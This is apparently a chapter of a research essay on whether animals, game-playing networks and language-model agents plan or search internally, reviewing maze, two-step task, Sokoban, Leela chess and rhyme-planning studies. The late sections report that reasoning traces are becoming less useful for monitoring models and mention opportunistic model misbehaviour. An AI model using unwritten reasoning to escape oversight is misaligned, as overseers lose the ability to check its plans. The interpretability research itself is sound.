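Detours are a harder test for stored predictions. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik trained rats in a maze with three paths to food, then blocked the shortest and recorded which path the rats chose next. Tolman argued that learned turns couldn't explain how quickly the rats found a good detour, and that they must have been acting with the goal in mind.

The basic successor representation fails when an agent encounters the barrier only from close by. On the ring of five places, an agent might learn at B that the road to A has closed. Its row for C would still predict reaching A by way of B, so from C it would set off toward B, just as agent 2 does. An agent that replays its experience could correct the row for C before its next trip and then take the detour from the start.

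If only the shortest path is blocked, rats could also make the same choice by following a ranked list of paths, trying path 1, then path 2, then path 3. Blocking a stretch shared by paths 1 and 2 better distinguishes a list from a map. After meeting the block on path 1, a rat following the list would try path 2 and meet the same block, while a rat using a map would go straight to path 3.

Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, tested people on a detour problem in which the shortest detour was a bad choice. Participants moved around a grid of 28 cells with invisible obstacles. In the first experiment, 19 people learned the best route well enough to be included. The researchers then blocked that route on 13 of 40 trials. The shortest detour crossed a cell where participants usually lost 75 points, so a longer one was better on average.

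Most participants planned well, and people could revise their plans after meeting the block. Fakhari and colleagues fitted 12 models to trials without a block, then used them to predict behaviour on trials with one. Model-based learning gave the best predictions. This comparison is better evidence of planning than a single successful detour, because simple rules such as taking the next shortest path predict different choices.

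But participants in the first experiment always had the same start and goal in these trials, so they could have learned the detour from earlier blocked trips. The third experiment varied both, so a memorised detour was less useful. Neither experiment rules out an agent that replays its experience between trips, because such an agent could make the same choices as a planner.

### The two-step task

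Tests that make a single change produce only a few informative choices. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the *two-step task* to distinguish the two kinds of learning over hundreds of choices. A participant first picks A or B. Picking A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, while picking B reverses these odds. Each state then offers two options, whose chances of paying out drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

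The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant thinks both states pay out half the time, picks A, lands in b and wins. The value of b rises from 0.5 to 0.6. For a planner, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so the planner switches to B. A simple model-free learner credits the win to A and picks A again. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns in people's choices, and many later researchers used the task to measure how much someone plans.

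An agent that uses stored predictions also reaches the planner's answer here. It can store that A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b 30% of the time, then multiply these numbers by the states' current values. The result is again 0.53 for A and 0.57 for B. The destinations never change, so the task tests only how people adjust to new rewards.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that an even simpler strategy can look like planning. An agent can treat the result of the last trial as a cue and learn a fixed response to each of four cues:

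| What happened last time | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win in a | A |
| No win in a | B |
| Win in b | B |
| No win in b | A |

This agent switches to B after picking A, landing in b and winning, as a planner would, but it has no model of the fact that B usually leads to b. Akam and colleagues also describe an agent that keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better and responds to that estimate in a fixed way. Its behaviour is even closer to a planner's because it takes several past trials into account.

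Akam and colleagues demonstrated both strategies in a simplified version of the task designed for animals. Common transitions happen 80% of the time. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. Both strategies earned more rewards than ordinary model-free learning, so a heavily trained animal has a reason to acquire them. In this version, an ordinary model-free learner could also look like a planner if researchers only compared each choice with the one before. Akam and colleagues confirmed that an improved analysis fixes that problem, but it doesn't distinguish a planner from the agent that uses the last result as a cue.

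People usually hear how the original task works before they start, which makes planning more plausible and leaves less need to learn fixed responses by trial and error. But planning hardly improves the win rate in the original version. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, a later analysis of the task, also found no benefit from planning. A person who appears not to plan in this version may therefore be able to plan but see no point in it. In the simplified version, by contrast, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%.

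Training can also produce the planner's pattern in a network that nobody designed to plan. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained a pair of networks with memory to earn rewards while keeping one of them simple. On a version of the two-step task, the network that controlled the agent's choices developed the model-based pattern, and the simpler one developed the model-free pattern. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the controlling network calculates where A and B lead or has learned responses like those in the four-line table.

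Swapping the usual destinations of A and B would help distinguish these possibilities. A planner that knows about the swap can change its choices at once, while an agent with the four fixed responses does the wrong thing after every win. But the swap has to be new to the agent. Moskovitz and colleagues' version included swaps announced by a cue, and an agent that has practised with such cues could learn another set of responses for them.

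### Predictions for each kind of agent

The table below shows the agent's expected first choice from the original starting point, after it has seen a change only at the place where the change happened. "Habit" means a stored response or model-free value, and "stored predictions" means the basic successor representation without replay. The search column assumes the agent has learned about the change and has time to plan.

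| Change | Habit | Stored predictions | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward at a familiar goal rises or falls | Repeats the old choice | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |
| A later step leads somewhere else | Repeats the old choice | Repeats the old choice until it has travelled the route again | Adjusts at once |
| A goal appears at a known place where the agent has never had one | Repeats the old choice | Adjusts if its past behaviour often led there, but may ignore a goal off its usual route | Finds a route if its map includes one |

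## Looking for search inside game-playing networks

An agent that replays its experience between trips can make the same choices as one that searches when it has to act, so behavioural tests can't always distinguish them. With a trained network, researchers can also record and change any number the network computes. Several teams have used this to look for plans inside networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

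### What would count as evidence

Five findings would each suggest that a network searches:

- Its activity contains future steps before the agent takes them.
- The plan improves over successive rounds of computation.
- The network takes up alternatives and drops the worse ones.
- When researchers edit the plan, the agent follows the edited version.
- The agent does better with more time to compute, especially on problems that need long plans.

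No single item is enough, but all five together would make a strong case for search. A route card also contains future steps, so an agent that read its card a few lines ahead would satisfy the first item. Extra time can help with tasks that don't involve planning, such as recognising a blurred picture. The third item is the hardest to explain by stored responses, because a network that only recalls an answer has nothing to reject.

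### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually test whether a network represents a future step by training a probe to predict that step from the network's internal activity. If the predictions are good, the information is in the activity. But the probe could also be computing the answer itself, so researchers keep it simple and compare it with a probe given only the network's input. The probes of the Craftax agent's internal activity did not outperform the input-only probes.

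Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose a network has two internal signals, A and B, that are both 1 when a box is about to go right and 0 otherwise, but only A affects later parts of the network. A probe could still predict perfectly from B whether the box will go right.

An *intervention* can distinguish the two signals. Changing signal A from 0 to 1 makes the box go right, while changing signal B has no effect. Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change to a network's activity will alter its behaviour somehow. The intervention should produce the predicted behaviour, and random changes of the same size should produce it much less often.

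### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban very well and behaves in some ways like a planner, although it has no built-in planner or model of the game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined one of these networks in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it by reinforcement learning for 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of new puzzles. The network is recurrent. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and its activity carries over from one round to the next. Each layer has 32 numbers for each square of the eight-by-eight board.

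Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner of this shape would keep notes about individual squares. They trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the player next step onto it, if ever?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off it, if ever?

Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes had only 32 × 5 = 160 adjustable numbers and took as input the activity for one square at a time. The researchers graded them with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false detections. They averaged it over the five answers so that "never", which is right for most squares, didn't dominate.

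For the box question, probes of the second layer scored about 0.93, while probes given only the contents of the square scored about 0.25. Extending both kinds of probe to the eight surrounding squares raised the board-only score to 0.52 but the second-layer score only to 0.95. The network therefore stores information about a box's future at the square concerned, and that information isn't visible on the board nearby. For the player's movements, probes of the third layer scored about 0.85, against 0.23 for the board alone.

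The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes of the board. The plan seems to be more like a map with arrows that show where each box should go but don't directly give the order of the moves.

### How the plan forms

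Bush and colleagues could watch plans develop by reading the arrows after each round of computation. In one puzzle, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next few rounds, arrows for a longer route replaced them. In other puzzles, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes switched to a free target.

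Some routes grew forward from a box and others grew backward from a target until the two parts met. Computer scientists call this *bidirectional search*, and it can greatly reduce the number of routes to consider. With three choices at each of 12 steps, a search from one end has to consider up to 3^12 = 531,441 routes, while two six-step searches from opposite ends have to consider only 2 × 3^6 = 1,458. The network also extended several routes at once, which standard search programs don't usually do.

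The network formed plans even on boards with no player, where its moves could have no effect. It also formed them on boards with five or six boxes, although it had trained with four. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new one, but it only sometimes changed its plan when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

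The researchers designed the puzzles in these examples to make the plans easy to see. In a more systematic test on 1,000 ordinary puzzles, they made the agent stand still for its first five steps. This gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, during which the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

They also built puzzles that become unsolvable if the agent acts too soon. One box is beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor permanently. The agent has to push that box aside first, which it can work out only by taking the far box into account.

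| Length of corridor | Extra steps needed to solve at least half the puzzles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

It's not obvious why an agent that recognised this kind of puzzle and recalled the answer would need more time for a longer corridor. Timing alone would be weaker evidence, because information in this network spreads mostly between neighbouring squares, so anything that depends on the far end of a corridor might take longer. But the researchers also saw the agent's planned path grow back from the far box. When that path reached the mouth of the corridor, the plan for the near box changed.

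The agent can also gain time on its own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute before it has to commit to a push. They showed that training rewards this behaviour. They could also read the network's plan about 50 steps ahead.

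### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which one box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random patterns of similar size.

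| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between patterns. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's patterns succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones. The network's arrows also showed a new route after the edits, so the edits had changed the plan and not just the next move.

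Edits could also replace thinking time. In another set of 200 corridor puzzles, the agent failed every one unless it had extra steps to think at the start. When the researchers wrote in the missing part of the plan, such as an arrow leading the player into the corridor, the agent solved puzzles it would otherwise have failed. This would be hard to explain if the arrows were only a by-product of some other process that chose the moves.

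### How a path grows

Bush and colleagues showed that the agent forms plans and follows them, but they inferred its planning method mostly from watching examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this method to the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. They found many of the same features in four more networks.

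In this network, particular sets of numbers correspond to directions. One set, for example, has a value for every square, and a high value means that a box on that square will go right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these sets *path channels*. The network uses them roughly as follows:

1. The sight of a box or a target activates a few squares next to it, which start a path.
2. Weights between neighbouring squares extend the path in a straight line, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
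3. Weaker weights start a turn. The path usually turns only where it can't go straight on.
4. Walls produce negative values. If a path runs into a wall, the negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can grow from an earlier square.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The fourth step is a form of backtracking, which agent 3 did on the ring when it found the way through B closed. To test this step, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive. The dead-end path then stayed in the network's plan, which continued straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in many puzzles where a path was about to shrink. The edit kept the path from shrinking 85.1% of the time when made in the channels that hold plans for the distant future, and 48.9% of the time in the channels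 for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses.

The weights in the second step contain some knowledge of the game, because they place activity on the square a box would reach if the agent pushed it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a world model, which the network learned without being trained to predict anything about the board.

Knowing the channels also made interventions more precise. By editing the channels for boxes, the researchers changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the channels that track the player, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to probes relying partly on signals that merely accompany the plan, like signal B in the example above. Their highest score, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that pass the next move to the output, but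 this is weak evidence of planning because editing those channels could change the action whether or not the agent had planned ahead.

The network normally finds short routes because they are the first to connect, not because it measures and compares them. Its training included a small penalty for every step, so a planner that scored its plans exactly would prefer the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to fill in, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

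Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. The case for search is strong, since the network generates routes, drops those that fail and acts on what remains. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective, which Hubinger's definition also requires. The channels mark targets as good and obstacles as bad, but the preference for short routes is only a side effect of the speed at which paths grow. The account is also incomplete, because the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels and don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

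### AI agents repeat the investigation

AI agents have since tried to make the same discoveries. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), a group of six language-model agents without internet access was given a trained Sokoban network and asked whether Sokoban-playing networks like it form internal plans. Du and Chung divided the main findings of the original study, which Chung had also worked on, into 11 parts and checked how many the agents rediscovered.

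Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. They did well at using probes to find information about the future, but less well at showing that the network used it, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. This may be because a researcher can train a probe as soon as there is something to predict, while a good intervention requires a specific idea of what the network does with the information. The original paper may have been in the models' training data, but other research systems built on similar models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so memory probably explains little of the result.

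### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs usually have explicit search code. In Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest, a network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a separate program uses it to explore possible continuations. The question is whether the network itself looks ahead when it processes a position once and suggests a move.

The network might not need to do any search of its own. During training, the separate program searches each position, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour. It could do this by storing patterns that tend to go with good moves, much as agent 2's table stores the results of somebody else's planning.

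In 2024, Jenner and colleagues gave the first evidence that Leela's network looks ahead. They used puzzles that had one clearly best line of play and were difficult for a weaker network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarise Jenner and colleagues' three experiments, all of which concern the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

First, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network's answer changed. They then copied the network's activity for a single square from the altered position into the original. Copying the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Next, they found a connection that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Cutting this connection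 made the network much less likely to choose the right first move. Finally, they trained probes to predict the player's second move from the network's activity. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this, the probes were right up to 90% of the time in puzzles that the network solved.

So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. This is weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban studies provide, because it shows that the network follows the correct line a short way, but not that it follows several lines and compares their outcomes.

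### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

Sandmann and colleagues tested which move the network would choose if its computation stopped early by applying its final move-choosing stage to the activity after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one. They found 8,648 such cases among puzzles that met Jenner and colleagues' criteria, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In 45.6% of the unsolved puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

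With so many layers, one will sometimes rank the right move first by chance. But in 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last stage of the last layer. There were also signs of look-ahead. Probes could predict the player's second move up to 79% of the time, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found made the correct first move less likely. In one puzzle, that move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

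In these puzzles, the network usually plays a safer move than the correct one. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and 68.3% of the moves the network chose instead were quiet ones. Its later layers generally give more weight to the safety of its own king and to the opponent's threats. That caution makes sense in most games. Removing the whole last layer lowers the network's playing strength by about 600 Elo points, enough to lose nearly every game against the full network.

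To test whether caution made the network abandon correct moves, the researchers shifted its activity in a direction that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, a technique called *steering*. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles in which it had previously abandoned the correct move.

This is good evidence that caution affects the choice, but it doesn't prove that the network had worked out all of those solutions. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network should solve more of them anyway. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It solved 62.4% of the puzzles that a middle layer had solved and the network had then abandoned, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that nearly half of the 519 were puzzles that no layer had solved. The higher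 rate for the abandoned solutions suggests that many of them were already present in the network.

The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault either. Sandmann and colleagues gave the abandoned puzzles to the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. As with the network that learned a good map of Manhattan but lost track of its position, finding the right process inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do. A behavioural test would have counted these puzzles as failures to look ahead.

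### Strong chess from one look at the board

Leela's network plays well without the separate search program. On the chess website Lichess, it reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300, depending on the speed of the game. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a different network, which also plays without a search program, on evaluations by Stockfish.

People often describe such networks as playing chess without search because no outside program explores the moves. The network may still look ahead internally, as Leela's does. Strong play alone doesn't show whether Ruoss and colleagues' network does this. It might have learned to look ahead, since its design resembles Leela's, or it might rely on very good stored judgements of positions. To find out, someone would have to repeat Jenner and colleagues' experiments on it.

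Any search inside one of these networks has to be short. Leela's network passes each position through its 15 layers once, however hard the best move is to find. It can't use extra time to improve its plan, as the Sokoban network can while the agent stands still. Leela's separate program makes up for this by running the network on many positions. With enough of this outside search, Leela also finds most of the moves that its network abandons.

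### How many goals

Leela's network looks ahead only to win at chess, and its evaluation of positions, like Stockfish's, is built around that goal. So even if its look-ahead counts as search, it belongs with Stockfish among agents that search for a single goal.

The Sokoban network is a slightly harder case. It accepts many goals in the sense that its targets can be anywhere, and an empty eight-by-eight board has 635,376 ways to place four of them. It also finds routes to targets in arrangements it has never seen. But the barge with two thrusters also accepted many goals, and it had only one narrow rule. The Sokoban network's goals are all of one kind, which is to get boxes onto marked squares. It cannot take in a goal such as lining the boxes up along a wall or keeping them away from the targets, and the weights that start each path from a box or a target would help little with either.

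None of the edits to the agent's plans changed its goal. Bush and colleagues made it take a longer way to the same targets, and Taufeeque and colleagues made it choose a different route for the same box. It would be more revealing to move the network's internal mark for a target to an empty square and see whether the planned paths extend towards it. If they did, the network could be retargeted from one square to another, which is about as much as A* can do on a road map without a new heuristic.

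## Language-model agents

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it act, for example by running code or making moves in a game, and returning the results to it as text. Such an agent accepts almost any goal someone can put into words, a far wider range than the Sokoban network's arrangements of boxes and targets. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that these agents complete tasks that take skilled people a day or more.

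This is impressive, but it doesn't show whether they plan, or where the planning happens. Suppose someone describes the ring of five places to a language model, says the road between A and B is closed, and asks for a route from C to A. The model might answer at once, in which case any planning happened inside the network. It might first write that the way through B is blocked and that it should try D. Or it might write a short program like agent 3, run it and copy out the result. The answer could be C, D, E, A in all three cases.

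### One pass through the network

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, which run through their layers once per token, and this limits how many steps they can carry out in sequence per token. If a network has 100 layers and each layer can extend a route by one road, the network can follow many routes in parallel, but none for more than 100 roads. The actual limit is lower because the network also needs some layers to read the question and choose a word, and backtracking from a dead end uses up more.

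A transformer can also use what it computed for earlier tokens, through a mechanism called *attention*. This gives it much more memory but doesn't allow longer chains of steps. The 30th layer can use what the first 29 layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what the 31st did. So a chain of steps inside the network can only move up through the layers, and it ends at the last one. A result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token.

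A hundred steps is still enough for some planning, so researchers have looked for plans inside single passes.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that the network's activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic says its researchers had instead guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

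The researchers then suppressed the signals for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", at one position in the text at a time. The edit changed the ending only when they made it at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a signal for a chosen word made the new line end with that word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it. The signal for "rabbit" made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison, and suppressing it led to a different phrase that suited "habit".

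This resembles some of the evidence from the Sokoban network. The model represents a future word, holds two candidates at once and follows the plan after researchers edit it. However, the researchers found signals for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and each plan covers only one line.

### Planning or improvising

A model could also rhyme by improvising. It could write most of the line, then pick a word that fits and rhymes with "grab it". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for planning inside a network. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write a context that leads up to it (*backward planning*). A model that represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas" meets only the first condition if it would have written "is"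 next anyway.

One study tested whether language models choose a word to fit one they have yet to write. It used five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models, and sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a". Some models that could work out the later word still failed to prepare for it, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

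When a model had correctly chosen "an", suppressing its signals for the later word, such as "accountant", made "an" less likely. When the same model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening these signals fivefold made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented the signals from acting through other parts of the network, so the signals for "accountant" weren't just promoting "an" directly. The model could have stored "an accountant" as a single phrase, though Hanna and Ameisen point out that this explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

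Planning one word ahead didn't extend to whole lines of verse. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early (forward planning), but they seldom shaped the line around it (backward planning). When the researchers steered models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, they found both kinds of planning, with more in larger models. Forward planning developed faster than backward planning.

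*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap between the information present in a model and the information it uses. The study tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the end of the first line, and did so better in larger models. But when the researchers replaced that activity, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model relied on that information.

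Other results suggest that planning is more common. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models, the smallest with about a billion parameters. The researchers could change the rhyme of a line or the answer to a question by steering the models' activity. This shows that an added signal can influence a later word, but not whether a model produces and uses such a signal by itself.

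Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested that question on four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he repeated the edit at the line break, adding a signal for a new word, the models wrote that word immediately, as the first word of the next line, in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Edits made just before the rhyme word did change the rhyme, though only two of his seven combinations of model and tool gave large effects.

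Jacopin chose signals by the words they promote, so his method could have missed a plan that took another form. He therefore also replaced all of the network's activity at the line break with its activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The models could presumably still use the original line when producing the rhyme. For these models on these poems, improvisation explains the results better than planning does.

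He also found that random signals tended to have their strongest effect just before the rhyme word, where they most directly affect the choice of the next word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only position that mattered was several words earlier, which makes that result harder to explain as a side effect of the method.

### Reasoning without writing

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a small, changing set of concepts that recent models hold in their activity and could put into words, whether or not they do. The researchers found these concepts by measuring how much each pattern of activity raises the chance, averaged over many texts, that a model will later write a given word. When they suppressed this set, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning it didn't write down.

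When a problem takes several steps, the intermediate answers appear among these concepts and affect the final answer. The model can also use a single concept to answer different questions. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

A planner needs to pass intermediate results from one operation to another, but answering a question in steps isn't the same as comparing plans. The concepts also become readable only after roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they are replaced by the next word, so only some of the network's layers are available for this kind of reasoning.

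### The written reasoning trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*, lets a model perform more serial steps than a single pass through its layers allows. A 100-layer network that writes 500 tokens can run up to 50,000 layers in sequence. Each new token carries at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 tokens, but later passes can read all the text already written.

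A trace can contain every part of a search. On the ring, the model can propose B, notice the closed road, reject that route and propose D. But the trace alone doesn't show that the model found the answer this way, because it could have learned to imitate the form from people's writing.

A stronger test is whether a model can plan in a situation it has never met. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game level in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had to transform a symbol to match a target before running out of energy. By the time it reached the level, the agent had worked out the rules well enough to predict all 252 moves recorded so far. It had no search tools, so it had to work out its routes and transformations itself. It could still plan well enough to finish the level, but it took 233 moves, compared with 65 when it had the tools.

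An agent that reasons in writing can also keep revisiting the same ideas. In another game, the agent had to fit pieces together by their connectors. When it wrote its theory of the rules in prose, it kept returning to the same rules and took 1,219 moves to finish a level, compared with 279 when it wrote the rules as a program.

The trace is easy to intervene on, because an investigator only has to edit the text. On the ring, they could change "the road from B to A is closed" to "the road is open" and let the model continue. If it now chooses B, the written line affects its route. If it still chooses D, it may be relying on the original question or on a route it worked out internally. Changing an early step is more informative than changing the last one, since a model that has just read "so I should go to B" may simply copy it.

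Anthropic researchers tried edits of this kind in 2023 and found that adding a mistake to a model's reasoning often changed its answer on some tasks but rarely on others. A newer model may also detect the edit. The study of unspoken concepts found that when researchers inserted text into a model's response that went against its usual preferences, the concept "but" became active inside the model.

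Traces are also becoming a less complete record of a model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the traces of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of an earlier model. So a short trace that mentions no alternatives is weak evidence that the model considered none.

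The network may also rely more on its middle and late layers as a task goes on. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped individual layers while models processed records of agents doing research, writing code and analysing tables. In one coding task, skipping a middle or late layer had little effect on later predictions in the first turn, but a large effect by the fourth. They attribute this to the growing complexity of the task. But the text also gets longer with every turn, and deeper processing of a long text doesn't have to involve planning.

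### A large collection of shallow circuits?

According to an argument from March 2026, language models can be very capable without being planners. On this view, a model is a vast collection of *circuits*, small computations of limited depth that share the same network. Each forward pass activates some of these circuits to produce a token, and the next pass activates others. The model resembles a lookup table that stores small procedures instead of finished answers, so it avoids the impossible size of a complete table.

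The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 shows what such circuits can be like. Anthropic's researchers found that it uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while the other uses the memorised fact that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did this, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school.

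Circuits become much more powerful when the output of one can be the input of another. With 1,000 circuits, there are 10^30 possible sequences of ten. A table would need an entry for each sequence, while the network only has to store the 1,000 circuits and some way of choosing the next one. According to the argument, this choice is shallow and depends on features of the problem that the network can compute quickly. Agents would then tend to try one familiar strategy after another, without using the details of a failure to build a complicated new plan. In the author's view, models often do behave this way, and their misbehaviour looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme.

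The author also suspects that a single token is too narrow a channel for general-purpose search, and compares the model to a row of copies of one person, each of whom hears what has been said so far, thinks for a second and adds a word. Critics replied that this comparison leaves out attention, which lets later copies also read much of what earlier ones were thinking. Attention does make the channel much wider, but only the written text allows more sequential steps than the network has layers.

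Other critics said the same argument would apply to people. Human short-term memory is small too, and experts such as firefighters often act on the first familiar pattern that fits. People can still plan by combining many quick thoughts. One commenter said more generally that a chain of reasoning can differ in kind from the mechanisms that produce each step.

Long reasoning traces can make it harder to tell whether a language model is searching. If one shallow circuit generates a route, another predicts where it leads and a third rules it out, the sequence is a search even though none of its parts is. The model is searching if it chooses its next step by predicting what each option would lead to, but if it follows cues that were associated with success in the past, it is using a bundle of heuristics.

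The original argument's most optimistic conclusion is that safety training could check the circuits one by one and remove the bad ones. The replies weaken this conclusion more than any other, because harmless steps can combine into a harmful plan.

### Familiar problems in disguise

Disguising a problem or changing its rules can test how far a model depends on familiar patterns. Blocksworld is an old planning puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, moving one at a time. In a renamed version, "pick up" might become "attack" and "stack" might become "overcome", while the rules stay the same. New place names on its map wouldn't affect Agent 3.

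Early language models did much worse on familiar problems when details such as names or starting positions were changed. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write long reasoning traces, solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems it was given but only about half of those whose terms had been renamed. Earlier models had solved almost none of the renamed problems. In 2023, GPT-4 was also worse at judging whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares.

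A lower score after names or rules change doesn't prove that a model wasn't searching. Names can help a genuine planner too, because anyone who knows that the objects are blocks can guess that the bottom one has to go down first. Changing the rules of chess also makes good heuristics worse, as the new goal did for Stockfish. Comparing models with people is therefore useful. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an essay from April 2026, predicts that a typical person will be only somewhat better at chess than at "chmess", a version with altered rules, while a typical language model will be far better at chess. The essay gives no scores for people or models.

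The essay's theory is that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. It makes an exception for rare tasks that a model can split into common ones, such as a request to both multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia. This exception makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any new problem has familiar parts. Finding the right way to divide a problem is also much of what a planner does.

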